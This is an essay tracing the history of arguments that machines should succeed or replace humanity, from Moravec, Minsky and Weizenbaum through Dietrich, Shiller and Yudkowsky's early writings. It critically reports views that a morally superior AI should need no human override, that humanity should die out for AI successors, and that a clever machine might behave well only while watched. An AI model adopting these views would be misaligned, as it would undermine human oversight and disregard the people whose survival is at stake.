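The patient lies awake beside a computer, with only the skull anaesthetized. A robot surgeon opens the skull, lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, scans the first few millimetres and writes a program that models that layer's behaviour. The computer runs the program on the same inputs that the tissue receives, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that replaces the tissue's signals with the simulation's, and should feel no difference. Once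 the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the old body dies, and the patient, who never lost consciousness or even a train of thought, is in a new body.

In an earlier version of the story, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. Moravec uses the surgery to argue against what he calls the body identity position, the common view that a person is the stuff of a particular body, so a copy would be an impostor. He held the pattern identity position, on which a person is the pattern and the process going on in the head and body, and the rest is "mere jelly". He argued that if no single step of the surgery kills the patient, the patient survives the loss of the entire brain, so a person can't be the material the body is made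 of.

The button is weaker evidence than it looks. If the simulated layer sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference even if something has been lost, because the report depends on those signals. The test can show that the simulation works, but the dispute is about whether that is enough for the person to survive.

Moravec also thought that a faithful copy made all at once is as good as the original, even if someone then disposes of the original. Gradual surgery does not support this stronger conclusion. An unbroken train of thought may reassure the surgical patient, but a person scanned and destroyed in one go does not obviously have that continuity. Moravec could reply that both procedures end with the same program in the same computer, so the speed of the operation can hardly matter. He did accept limits, writing that if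 two copies lived separately for a year, whoever killed one would be the murderer of a unique human being.

Hans Moravec offered a form of immortality in which transferred minds would keep trading their memories for better ones, because nobody could carry all of civilization's knowledge. He wrote that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Someone who transferred their mind to avoid dying might eventually find little of themselves left. He also wanted to include dolphins, elephants and whales, and to save whatever even the simplest organisms had encoded in their DNA. He seems to have cared about exploring the universe and preserving what minds had learned at least as much as he cared about remaining himself.

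### Minsky's complaints

Minsky set out his views most fully in a *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). Much of it is a list of ways humans are badly made.

Minsky thought people die too soon. Better health care has raised the average lifespan, but he noted that the longest lives still end near 115 years. He argued that natural selection favours those who reproduce early and does little to preserve adults once their young can manage without them. A computer can restore its programs from a spare copy, but our bodies have no catalogue of which cells belong where, so they cannot repair large-scale damage. He thought we could replace most organs, since he saw hearts as merely clever pumps, and muscles and bones as motors and beams.

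Minsky also argued that people learn too slowly. He cited experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which nobody could learn and later remember more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Memorizing the complete works of Shakespeare would take at least four years. As Minsky admitted, the experiments do not much resemble real life, and a count of bits leaves out most of what a person gets from reading Shakespeare.

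Minsky thought that human wisdom had reached a plateau, that people had yet to learn how to reconcile their own wants with the good of the world, and that they were so bad at important decisions that they left them to chance when they could. He was complaining as a reformer and not only as an engineer, but he blamed the failure on slow brains and limited capacity rather than on cruelty or selfishness.

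When Minsky tried out these ideas on several audiences, he was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to think life was already too long. They asked whether they would be bored or outlive their friends. Minsky suspected them of secretly fearing that they did not deserve to live so long, and he wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries to find out all the things they wanted to know. Minsky's suspicion seems unfair, since wanting to live among one's friends is a good reason not to want to outlive them.

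He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children", and he preferred not to think in terms of "us" and "them". This answer does not distinguish between two futures that a person might judge very differently. In one, people replace their own worn-out parts, including their brains, until they are machines. In the other, someone builds new minds from scratch and the existing people die. Most of the article is about the first, and the word "children" makes the second sound like a continuation of it.

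### What the interviewers heard

Two books from the mid-1980s drew on conversations with people in and around these laboratories. For *The Tomorrow Makers* (1986), the journalist Grant Fjermedal interviewed leading researchers and also their students, reasoning that the famous researchers don't always do most of the work. The first five chapters are about Moravec and his protégés. After visiting the major centres in the United States and Japan, Fjermedal told Hirsh that people there took Moravec's ideas seriously.

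Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor, told Fjermedal that a machine can last forever, and that if it doesn't, "you can always make backups". He feared that he belonged to the last generation to die, though some of his students might live a little longer. The remark is wistful and contains no complaint about other people.

A researcher could believe in thinking machines without accepting any of this. Allen Newell, another founder of the field and a colleague of Moravec's at Carnegie Mellon, told Hirsh that little stood in the way of building intelligent machines. But he said that capturing an existing mind, with the biological circumstances that produced it, was entirely different.

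Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, later tried to show that the forecasts followed from the forecasters' fear of dying. According to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), she gave a talk in 1993 in which she plotted the year each person had predicted we would be able to download minds against the year that person would turn seventy. The years matched in every case. The result is probably revealing, but Moravec and Sussman don't obviously fit it. Moravec was 39 when he told Hirsh that mind transfer would become plausible in 50 to 100 years, by which time he would be at least 89, and Sussman did not expect to live to see it.

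Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, interviewed more than 400 people, about half of them children, for *The Second Self* (1984). She devoted a chapter to MIT's student hackers, who spent most of their waking hours programming. Many of them found people unpredictable and computers safe, and she thought the computer let someone be a loner without feeling alone. Some treated their bodies as a nuisance and went without sleep to see how far they could push their minds. In Kidd's terms these students look a little like Fugitives, but shyness explains their withdrawal at least as well as a low opinion of humanity does. Preferring the company of computers is also different from wanting them to replace humanity.

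### Weizenbaum's charge and the replies

Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed that people responded to it as if it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he accused his colleagues of holding a diminished view of human beings.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, summarized the book's argument. Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into a language. He concluded that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan noted that the first premise is harder to apply than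 it sounds, because we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for example when we vote.

Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon was one of Weizenbaum's main targets. Simon had proposed that an ant is quite simple, and that its behaviour looks complicated mostly because its surroundings are. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and said he believed this held for the whole man. Weizenbaum (1975) objected in *Partisan Review* that Simon's evidence came from tasks such as number puzzles and memorizing, and that a real test might look at people in grief. This seems a fair criticism of the evidence. But Simon's hypothesis is about how complicated people are, and someone could believe it and still think each person matters enormously.

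John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a severe review of Weizenbaum's book for *Physics Today*. One reader, in a letter headed *Book-review complaint* (1977), thought it very unfortunate that the magazine had chosen a man whose work the book attacked. Weizenbaum, who had seen a draft of the review, replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he knew of no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. He also feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

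McCarthy answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that people who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, so a difference in experience need not prevent understanding. The example is weaker than he thought, because those people still have human bodies and parents, and know hunger and fear. He was more persuasive in objecting to Weizenbaum's habit of calling some research "obscene", asking how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it.

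Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote a gentler reply, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976). He said that AI researchers keep discovering how good people are at problems that are very hard to compute, and that "familiarity breeds great respect, not contempt". But he agreed with Weizenbaum that it would be bad to encourage the belief that a human being is only a machine.

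In a review headed *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg addressed the fear that a mechanical view of people leads to cruelty. He pointed out that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, firmly believed in a special life force and thought that one people or creed had more than its share of it. This is a good answer to the claim that atrocity requires a mechanical view of people, but it doesn't rule out that such a view makes some atrocities easier to accept.

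These men were replying to a book about psychotherapy programs and military computing, twelve years before *Mind Children* appeared. Weizenbaum later told Pörksen that calling people "meat machines", a phrase he credited to Minsky, makes the possible end of humanity seem bearable. Moravec is some evidence for that. He also shows a gap in Kuipers's defence, because an engineer can greatly admire the human brain and still want to replace it with something faster. Weizenbaum also said that Moravec despised the body, that men in AI envied women's ability to bear children, and that the dream of a perfect new man resembled Nazi ideology. A fondness for the word "children" is weak evidence of envy, and contempt for the body would not amount to contempt for the whole person, since Moravec wanted to save the rest.

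### Religious explanations

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that these hopes were Christian ones in disguise. From the early Middle Ages, he wrote, some Christians saw the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, and engineers inherited this ambition even after many of them had stopped believing in God. In his account, AI researchers treat the mind as the immortal, godlike part of a person and the body as a burden. This fits the talk of resurrection and the impatience with the body. But Noble applies the same explanation to atomic weapons, space flight and genetic engineering, and an explanation that general has trouble accounting for differences between individuals. Newell and Moravec worked at the same university and presumably inherited the same Christian tradition, yet Newell doubted that anyone could capture an existing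 mind in a machine, while Moravec was counting on it. Weizenbaum, whom Pörksen remembers as a mystic, found the whole project repellent.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, compared popular books by Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he found the same pattern in both: a world divided into good and bad, a feeling of not being at home in it, and the expectation of a new world where people will live in purified bodies. He also thought that such books brought the field prestige and helped it attract money. That helps explain why roboticists wrote about eternity for the general public when their machines could barely cross a room, but it explains less about what they privately wanted. The pattern also fits Minsky's circle badly in one respect, because his friends found this world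 so interesting that they wanted centuries more of it. Neither Minsky nor Moravec described a future in which the wicked are punished.

Much of this may have a simpler explanation. Anyone who doesn't want to die and thinks the mind is a kind of program has an obvious reason to hope for a better computer to run it on, whether or not the story of Adam influences them.

The texts point mainly to a transcendence motive. Moravec and Minsky complained about death, slow neurons, small memories and fragile protein, and they wanted more life and more understanding for themselves. Minsky's remarks on wisdom also suggest a slight reformist motive. Neither man condemned humanity morally in these writings, so "misanthropic" is the wrong word. But they were content for the human species to end, provided that minds of some kind continued, and Moravec dismissed as "human chauvinists" those who would prefer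 a body that kept more of the original human limitations. People who want to remain ordinary humans have reason to worry about that attitude, even if it was kindly meant.

### Safety while the machines were distant

Moravec thought the best machines of the 1980s had mental lives about as rich as those of insects, and the safety measures he proposed in *After Life* were suited to a household robot. The robot would learn from internal signals of success and trouble. Its owner could say "bad!" when it vacuumed at the wrong moment, and a module that detected distress in other beings would send a trouble signal, so that the robot learned to act kindly. He also saw that the signals might grow until they left the robot with a phobia or an addiction. This is a recognizable sketch of training by human feedback, but he did not ask whether it would work on a machine much cleverer than its owner.

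Other people in the field thought about oversight of the programs they already had. Buchanan wanted programs that could show their reasoning and managers who were willing to overrule them. Kuipers insisted that a human is responsible for any act of a machine. Weizenbaum went further and asked scientists to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Buchanan objected that this would rule out almost anything interesting enough to be used in the next century. He preferred the policy of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had also warned of people impatient with human unreliability. Buchanan's objection was reasonable, but Weizenbaum's rule would have applied very well to superintelligence.

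Minsky asked what our mind-children should know, how many of them we should make and who should decide. He also advised care with anything that might be able to reproduce itself, including humans, but he offered no method for answering these questions or following this advice.

The wish to be succeeded by machines does not by itself explain the lack of work on control, because Weizenbaum, who hated that wish, did not work on control either. He told Pörksen that we need not fear becoming the robots' pets, since such machines were many generations away, if they were possible at all. The danger, he said, was in what people were already coming to believe about themselves. The machines' distance is a weaker excuse for Moravec, who expected them within about forty years. He thought nobody could stop them, and his remedy for being outclassed was an operation to join them, which would not help people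 who did not want it.

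## Eric Dietrich's argument that morality requires our replacement

Moravec and Minsky were content for machines to succeed us, but neither of them argued that humanity was too wicked to keep. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher of AI at Binghamton University in New York State, has argued just that. His first paper on the subject appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He returned to it in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), an article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, and again in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a chapter in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

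1. We are morally required to become more moral than we are.
2. Evolution has set a limit on how moral human beings can become, and the limit is too low.
3. Human-level intelligence is worth preserving, along with the art and science it produces.
4. We could build moral machines with this intelligence but without the evolutionary past that makes us behave badly.
5. So we should build them and then die out.

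Dietrich thinks we are obliged to get better at morality, though not at mathematics or music. People do horrible things to each other and to other animals every day, and we can't stop without becoming better than we are.

For Dietrich, becoming better means completing what he calls the Copernican turn. Children learn that other people have fears, hopes and pains like their own. The harder step is to see that since I matter, and others are like me, they matter too. Someone who makes this turn stops treating himself as the centre, as Copernicus stopped treating the Earth as the centre of the universe. Dietrich thinks this takes sympathy as well as reasoning.

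In 2007 Dietrich added an ecological charge, citing biologists who thought humans could cause a fifth of all living species to disappear within thirty years. He concluded that "humans are asteroids".

It seems fair to treat this as a view Dietrich held, since he defended the conclusion for ten years and answered objections to it, but it is hard to tell how much he meant as provocation. He headed the plan "A Modest Proposal", after Swift's satire about eating babies, and opened the 2011 chapter with a joke about a species that could have been great but settled for sneakers with lights in them. His position combines a misanthropic verdict with a reformist plan. In Kidd's terms he is an activist, though his project would also give an Enemy of Mankind what he wanted.

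### The evidence that we are bad by nature

Dietrich sets aside Hitler, Pol Pot and other people capable of extraordinary evil, and asks why ordinary people behave badly. This is a good choice for a misanthrope, because it blocks the reply that a few monsters are to blame. He answers that evolution left us with strong preferences for our kin, our own group and mating, and that each leads to serious wrongs.

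His example for kin is child abuse. He cites Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's 1988 book *Homicide* for the claim that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will be abused or killed. He compares this with langurs, monkeys whose males kill the previous leader's infants when they take over a troop. Very few stepfathers kill anyone, and later research supports a weaker claim. When Gavin Nobes and colleagues re-examined the British evidence in 2019, they found that stepfathers killed young children at about 16 times the rate of genetic fathers, where Daly and Wilson had reported more than a hundred times. The figure fell to about six after the team allowed for the fathers' ages, and children over four were at no extra risk.

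Dietrich relies mostly on theory for his claims about group hostility. He thinks competition between groups of early humans favoured people who cooperated with their own side and fought the others. Biologists still dispute how much this kind of group selection shaped us. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people favour their own group, but what they treat as their group is flexible, as Dietrich himself says. In an experiment that Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides also published in 2001, people saw a quarrel between two racially mixed teams. When the teams wore different coloured shirts, it took less than four minutes for viewers to rely much less on race to keep track of who was who.

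Dietrich's weakest evidence concerns rape, where he follows Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's *A Natural History of Rape* (2000). He writes that most victims are between 16 and 22, close to the peak of fertility, which suggests that the behaviour evolved for reproduction. But in a review of the book, the biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry cited an American survey in which 29% of victims had been under eleven. Thornhill and Palmer themselves disagreed on whether rape is an adaptation or a by-product of other adaptations. Dietrich thinks it is part of the human blueprint either way. But reading is also a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and whole societies have done without it, so a by-product need not be part of the blueprint.

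Dietrich's argument requires much more than the claim, which few scientists would deny, that evolution played some part in human aggression, jealousy and favouritism.

### Whether there is a limit

Dietrich's argument requires a limit on how well people can behave. He mostly offers evidence that people are capable of behaving badly, and he says this capacity is the issue. But someone who is capable of cruelty and never acts on it does no harm.

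Conduct has changed a great deal while our genes have stayed nearly the same. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide rates in Western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the late twentieth century. Dietrich's own example of progress is the abolition of slavery, which whole societies thought perfectly decent 150 years ago and which he says every nation now outlaws. He stresses how long abolition took and how many people still practise slavery. His complaint about the speed of moral progress is fair, but it doesn't show that progress will stop.

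Dietrich also says that education and a good upbringing don't work. Thornhill and Palmer thought otherwise, and proposed a course to teach young men about the evolved impulses they should learn to resist. There is probably some level of goodness that human beings can't reach, but nobody knows what it is. Dietrich's argument works only if that level is so low that humanity isn't worth keeping.

The limit also casts doubt on the duty to improve. Philosophers generally accept that people can't have a duty to do the impossible, so if evolution prevents us from becoming better, we aren't obliged to. Building a better being wouldn't fulfil the duty either, since a liar doesn't become honest by raising an honest child. Dietrich could reply that the real duty is to reduce harm by whatever means. That is more plausible, but he would then have to count human extinction as a harm.

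Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) report in *Human Extinction and AI* that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, like Dietrich, think our moral psychology is unfit for the future, but want to improve it by biomedical means so that we can avoid extinction. Although their plan has problems of its own, it shows that someone can have a low opinion of evolved human morals without wanting humanity replaced.

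### Building the better robots

The machines would need sympathy, which is a feeling, so they would have to be conscious. Dietrich thinks making them conscious will take no extra work. He reasons that we are conscious machines made of meat, so a machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too. Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought conscious computers were possible in principle. That is a much weaker claim than Dietrich's, because there might be several ways to build an intelligent machine, and only some of them might produce feelings.

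Sympathy is harder still. Dietrich admits that there are plenty of intelligent evil people, so intelligence isn't enough. He says that the machine will make the Copernican turn and that this will give rise to sympathy, but earlier in the chapter he described sympathy as part of the turn. His account is therefore circular, and it doesn't tell an engineer how to give a machine either one. Knowing that others have fears and hopes doesn't guarantee sympathy, since a skilled torturer knows this about his victim and uses the knowledge to choose his methods.

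In 2007 Dietrich had suggested another approach, programming the machines with our best moral theories. Later in the same article he says that the machines won't know whether right and wrong depend on an action's ends or on the action itself. Those theories disagree on this question, so the programmers would have to choose among them.

Dietrich also expected researchers to discover the algorithms of the human mind and then remove some of those that make us behave abominably. AI companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and then trained them further to behave well, and nobody can simply find the part responsible for cruelty and take it out. These systems lack our past in the sense that they never had to compete for mates or protect their young, but they learned from people who had that past.

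Language models do seem to inherit human tendencies. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment in which ChatGPT took tests of traits such as trust, fairness and cooperation and behaved much like a randomly chosen person. In a 2024 study by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, language models completed sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and tended to write favourably about "we" and with hostility about "they", about as much as people do. This bias is very close to the group preference that Dietrich wanted to leave behind. Hu's team also found that different training could reduce it considerably, so Dietrich may have been right that machines are easier to reform than people. Still, an engineer would have to do this for each fault, including any that nobody had noticed.

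*Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* also presents a more general difficulty. Successors built on human concepts might not be much better than us, and if they were completely different from us, human ideas of good and bad would not apply to them. Dietrich says it will be obvious that the machines are our betters, but people disagree about which human traits are worth passing on, and they would decide using their supposedly defective moral sense.

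People can recognize when others behave better than they do. A man who drinks too much can see this in his sober brother, and we could probably see that a machine lied less than we do. It would be much harder to tell whether a machine cleverer than us was good or only behaved well while we were watching. A machine might also be so far ahead of us morally that its decisions looked monstrous, and we would then have no way to tell it from one that really was monstrous.

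Another objection is that our kind of intelligence may not be worth passing on. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) presents general intelligence as a self-undermining trait that brings nuclear war and engineered pandemics along with its benefits. If that is right, beautiful art and experiences do not justify creating new beings with the same dangerous trait. Dietrich could reply that our wars come from our moral failings, so equally intelligent but moral machines would be safe. But well-meaning people also cause accidents, and more intelligent beings could cause larger ones.

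### Machines without awe

Dietrich took the most trouble to answer the objection that the machines might feel no awe, take no risks, make neither art nor profound science, and just spend their time being good. This might happen because he would give them a thoroughly scientific view of the world, to prevent them from drawing unfair distinctions between groups. People had to work toward that view from mystery and reverence, having once seen the sun as a god, but the machines would have it from the start. He calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless.

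Dietrich answers that philosophy would save the machines. They would be conscious but unable to explain why. They would find that Aristotle's philosophical problems are still open even though his physics is obsolete, and they would begin to wonder what was going on. "Such wondering can turn to wonder," he writes, and some machines would become philosophers.

This picture is appealing, perhaps especially to a philosopher, and it shows how a being with a scientific outlook might still be amazed. It gives less reason to expect art. It also doesn't address the more obvious objection that people would have to disappear, however much wonder the machines felt.

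### Why people would have to go

Dietrich says little about why people must leave once the better machines exist. He writes that our continued existence would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". A pointless existence does not need to be ended, and if ours is detrimental, machines much wiser than us might be able to stop us from doing damage or teach us to behave. It would be strange to assume that machines able to run a planet well could do neither.

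The Copernican turn itself counts against humanity's exit. It means recognizing that the hopes and fears of others matter, and billions of people hope to live and to have children. Their hopes don't stop mattering because somebody better comes along. A hospital may replace a mediocre surgeon with a good one because the surgeon's job exists for the patients, but human lives don't exist to serve others in that way. A machine that had fully made the turn would presumably see this, and might want us to stay.

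In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) support building artificial successors only as insurance, in case nothing could save us. They reject the idea that human imperfection justifies using these successors to hasten our extinction. John Danaher goes a little further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. His argument supports having artificial children, which people could do while still having biological ones.

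### Derek Shiller's version without the condemnation

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller published *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which reaches almost the same conclusion, mainly out of concern for well-being. Shiller mentions that we are aggressive, callous and cruel, but his complaints also include joint pain, unfulfillable desires and death. His argument would still work if everybody were kind, provided that our lives were much worse than the ones we could create.

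Shiller assumes that we will be able to make conscious machines with whatever traits we like. He relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should make later generations much better off whenever we can do it at a "comparatively low cost" to ourselves, even if this changes who will exist. Most people accept that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving a ruined climate to our descendants. Yet a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from our choice would not have existed without it. If the choice is wrong, it can't be because it makes those people worse off than they would have been. Shiller thinks it is wrong because we chose a worse future over a better one. He thinks the same reasoning obliges us to choose a much better future when doing so requires little sacrifice.

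Land, energy and effort are limited. Shiller concludes that if the resources that sustain human beings could sustain artificial creatures with far better lives, we should let humanity end and give the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". He isn't sure that refusing would be wrong, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children.

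Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that we could give our creations as much imperfection as is good for them, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery. The second is that we could improve human beings instead. He answers that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's variety. He thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans in small communities would be enough.

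In a footnote he goes further, finding it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much, and use the resources for artificial creatures. Dietrich, by contrast, wanted humans gone partly so that other animals could live. The two philosophers agree that better beings should replace us but disagree about whether to spare other animals, which is a reason to doubt that the rest of us would recognize a better successor.

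Shiller's argument looks weakest in its claim of a "comparatively low cost". Many people would consider it an enormous loss to have no grandchildren and to know that their language, their religion and every unfinished human project would end. He calls such attachments understandable but compares them to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. This is a charge of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. But a racist neglects the interests of actual people, while the artificial creatures don't exist yet, so declining to create them neglects nobody's interests. Shiller could answer that future humans don't exist yet either, and that we still owe them a decent climate. But some future people will exist whatever we do about the climate, and it is easier to see why we owe something to them than why we owe existence to anyone.

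Shiller says readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He suggests that they might deny that we could ever know whether machines have minds, find something irreplaceable in us, or hold that we owe little to the future. *Eigenism* (2026) takes the second course. It grants that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, have reason to replace humans, who are fragile and need many resources, with many contented digital minds. But it argues that individuals carry the most moral weight when they contribute something irreplaceable to the group, so a billion interchangeable machines would not automatically outweigh us. This protects people only while they can offer something that machines can't. It also seems to give little weight to newborn babies, who have yet to contribute.

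Few philosophers seem to have replied to Dietrich or Shiller by name. Crealectics' 2019 blog post *The Naivety of Transhumanists* objects that language and writing already made humans partly artificial and better off, so we have been doing what Shiller recommends all along. But learning to write didn't require anyone to die out. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a better point about the difference between changing and being replaced. It says that chimps evolving into humans is very different from chimps raising llamas for meat and the llamas becoming clever and good, peacefully sterilizing the chimps and taking over.

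*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes the opposing case. It argues that if people refuse to say what is valuable and tell everyone to pursue their own desires, humans will be replaced anyway, because some people desire to build powerful AI. If they do say what is valuable, a machine might have more of it. This last step assumes that what we value is a quality one being can have more of than another. But parents value their child, and they wouldn't exchange her for a happier or more virtuous one.

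### Goodness without human control

Most people who work on AI safety want machines that behave well and want humans to be able to correct them when they don't. Dietrich's argument leaves no role for human correction. If the machines are morally superior to us, a human override would let the worse judge overrule the better one, and once humans were gone, nobody would be left to use it.

This ought to make a follower of Dietrich unusually cautious. If the successors turned out to be cruel or had no feelings, no human would be left to put things right. Such a follower should want years of testing before the machines replaced us. Dietrich shows little of this worry. He writes in 2011 that the machines would become our moral superiors instantly, and adds that "it follows that they wouldn't kill us". It does follow if the machines are moral, but nobody knows how to ensure that they are. In 2007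 he had allowed that some machines would probably be bad or defective, and said only that someone would have to deal with them.

Dietrich also gives no rule about how people should leave. Leaving "with some dignity" sounds voluntary, but only Shiller explicitly rules out force. A less scrupulous reader could accept Dietrich's moral case for replacing humanity and ignore his call for dignity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which more people want to destroy humanity, and lists among their motives the hope of a fresh start with AI that lacks our flaws. There seems to be no record of anyone acting on Dietrich's papers, or of an AI company changing a safety practice because of them.

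Dietrich's recent work takes a different position. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should complement human beings and work with them as a colleague. They think it would be immoral to build machines with a human-like psychology, because such machines could suffer and would probably fear death. This objection also applies to the robots he proposed earlier. They still dislike the goal of aligning AI with human values, which they say makes machines subservient to human desires, including the desire for control.

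## Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind, 1996 to 2004

As a teenager in the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky trusted, like Dietrich, that sufficiently clever machines would turn out to be good, and he wanted someone to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. By 2004 he thought that a superintelligence could easily destroy everything people value unless its makers first solved a very hard design problem. He never stopped wanting minds greater than ours to exist, so his case shows that someone's attitude to safety can change greatly while the ideal behind it stays much the same. He published many of his early ideas before he had an organisation to defend, so they are better evidence of his motives than most AI builders' statements are of theirs.

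### The Extropians list

The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More in California in the late 1980s and spent the 1990s arguing on an email list. They hoped to stop ageing, copy their minds into computers, settle space and use nanotechnology to build almost anything atom by atom. They also distrusted governments. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) traces its author's movement back through the anarcho-capitalism of people like them to libertarian science fiction.

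Many of them were interested in the Singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which minds greater than ours appear and we can no longer predict the future. Vinge joined a debate about it on the list in September 1998, along with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

Yudkowsky grew up wanting to explore the galaxy, live more or less forever and make his mind faster. Then he read a sentence about the Singularity in a library book by Vinge and thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, aged 17, he told the list about his essay "Staring into the Singularity". The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), says that the essay tries to convey how incomprehensible smarter beings would be, and that it includes an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" People didn't yet know what life was for, so the interim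 goal was to make a mind that could find out.

### Choosing between people and their successors

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a post to the list, he recalled that he had once been sure the "Powers", meaning superintelligences, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race. Given that humanity must die eventually, he asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"?

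In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky imagines knowing for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, and calls this the "Shiva-Singularity". Even then, he writes, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to make something better is less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He much preferred what he called Apotheosis, in which every human would go on growing without end.

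This is successionism, at least as a second choice, and it goes further than Moravec, who had planned to join the machines. But it does not seem to come from contempt for people. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky complains about what people suffer, including child abuse, torture, old age and 150,000 deaths a day. He wanted "to heal this planet", and he wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see it. He was mostly a reformer with a large transcendence motive. He also insisted that anyone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity had to expect to die too, and he refused to accept as members of his movement people who wanted the Singularity only for themselves.

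He did have a low opinion of human judgement. A list member called den Otter wanted humans to enhance themselves gradually into superintelligences instead of building AIs. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was too slow and added, "I trust humans even less than I trust AIs."

Some of this was probably bravado. People on the list tried to be hard to shock, and Yudkowsky joked about using these ideas to shock people at parties. Still, he argued for the same position in several essays over about three years, which is much better evidence that he meant it than a single post would be.

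### Why speed looked safe

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) makes the main argument, which starts from the claim that "questions of morality are questions of truth". It argues that a superintelligence would be very good at finding out what is true, and so would find out what is right. An AI might start with arbitrary goals, but it would keep rewriting itself, and if at any stage it could see no reason for such a goal, it would lose that goal permanently. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence the rational goals would be certain to win. He expected ordinary human wishes, including the wish to go on enjoying chocolate, to lose.

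Perhaps nothing is really right or wrong. Yudkowsky thought this moderately probable but said that it "cancels out" when one decides what to do. In symbols, let p be the probability that life has some real meaning. Suppose that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth V and not building one is worth W. If life has no meaning, both choices are worth nothing. Then

value of building − value of not building = p(V − W) + (1 − p)(0 − 0) = p(V − W).

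Unless p is zero, which choice is better depends only on V and W, and V should be larger if the machine will do whatever is right. This explains how Yudkowsky could say in 1998 that his commitment hardly changed as the probabilities of the outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to cause a short war that might leave nobody alive. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) therefore set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, for an AI that could improve itself. On the list, den Otter argued that any superintelligence other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, so a rational person would delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that if only one human could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and nobody's chance of winning could be better than one in a hundred. He thought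 people would do better to build an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. Between runaway nanotechnology and a superintelligence, he would "take [his] chances on the benevolence of the Power".
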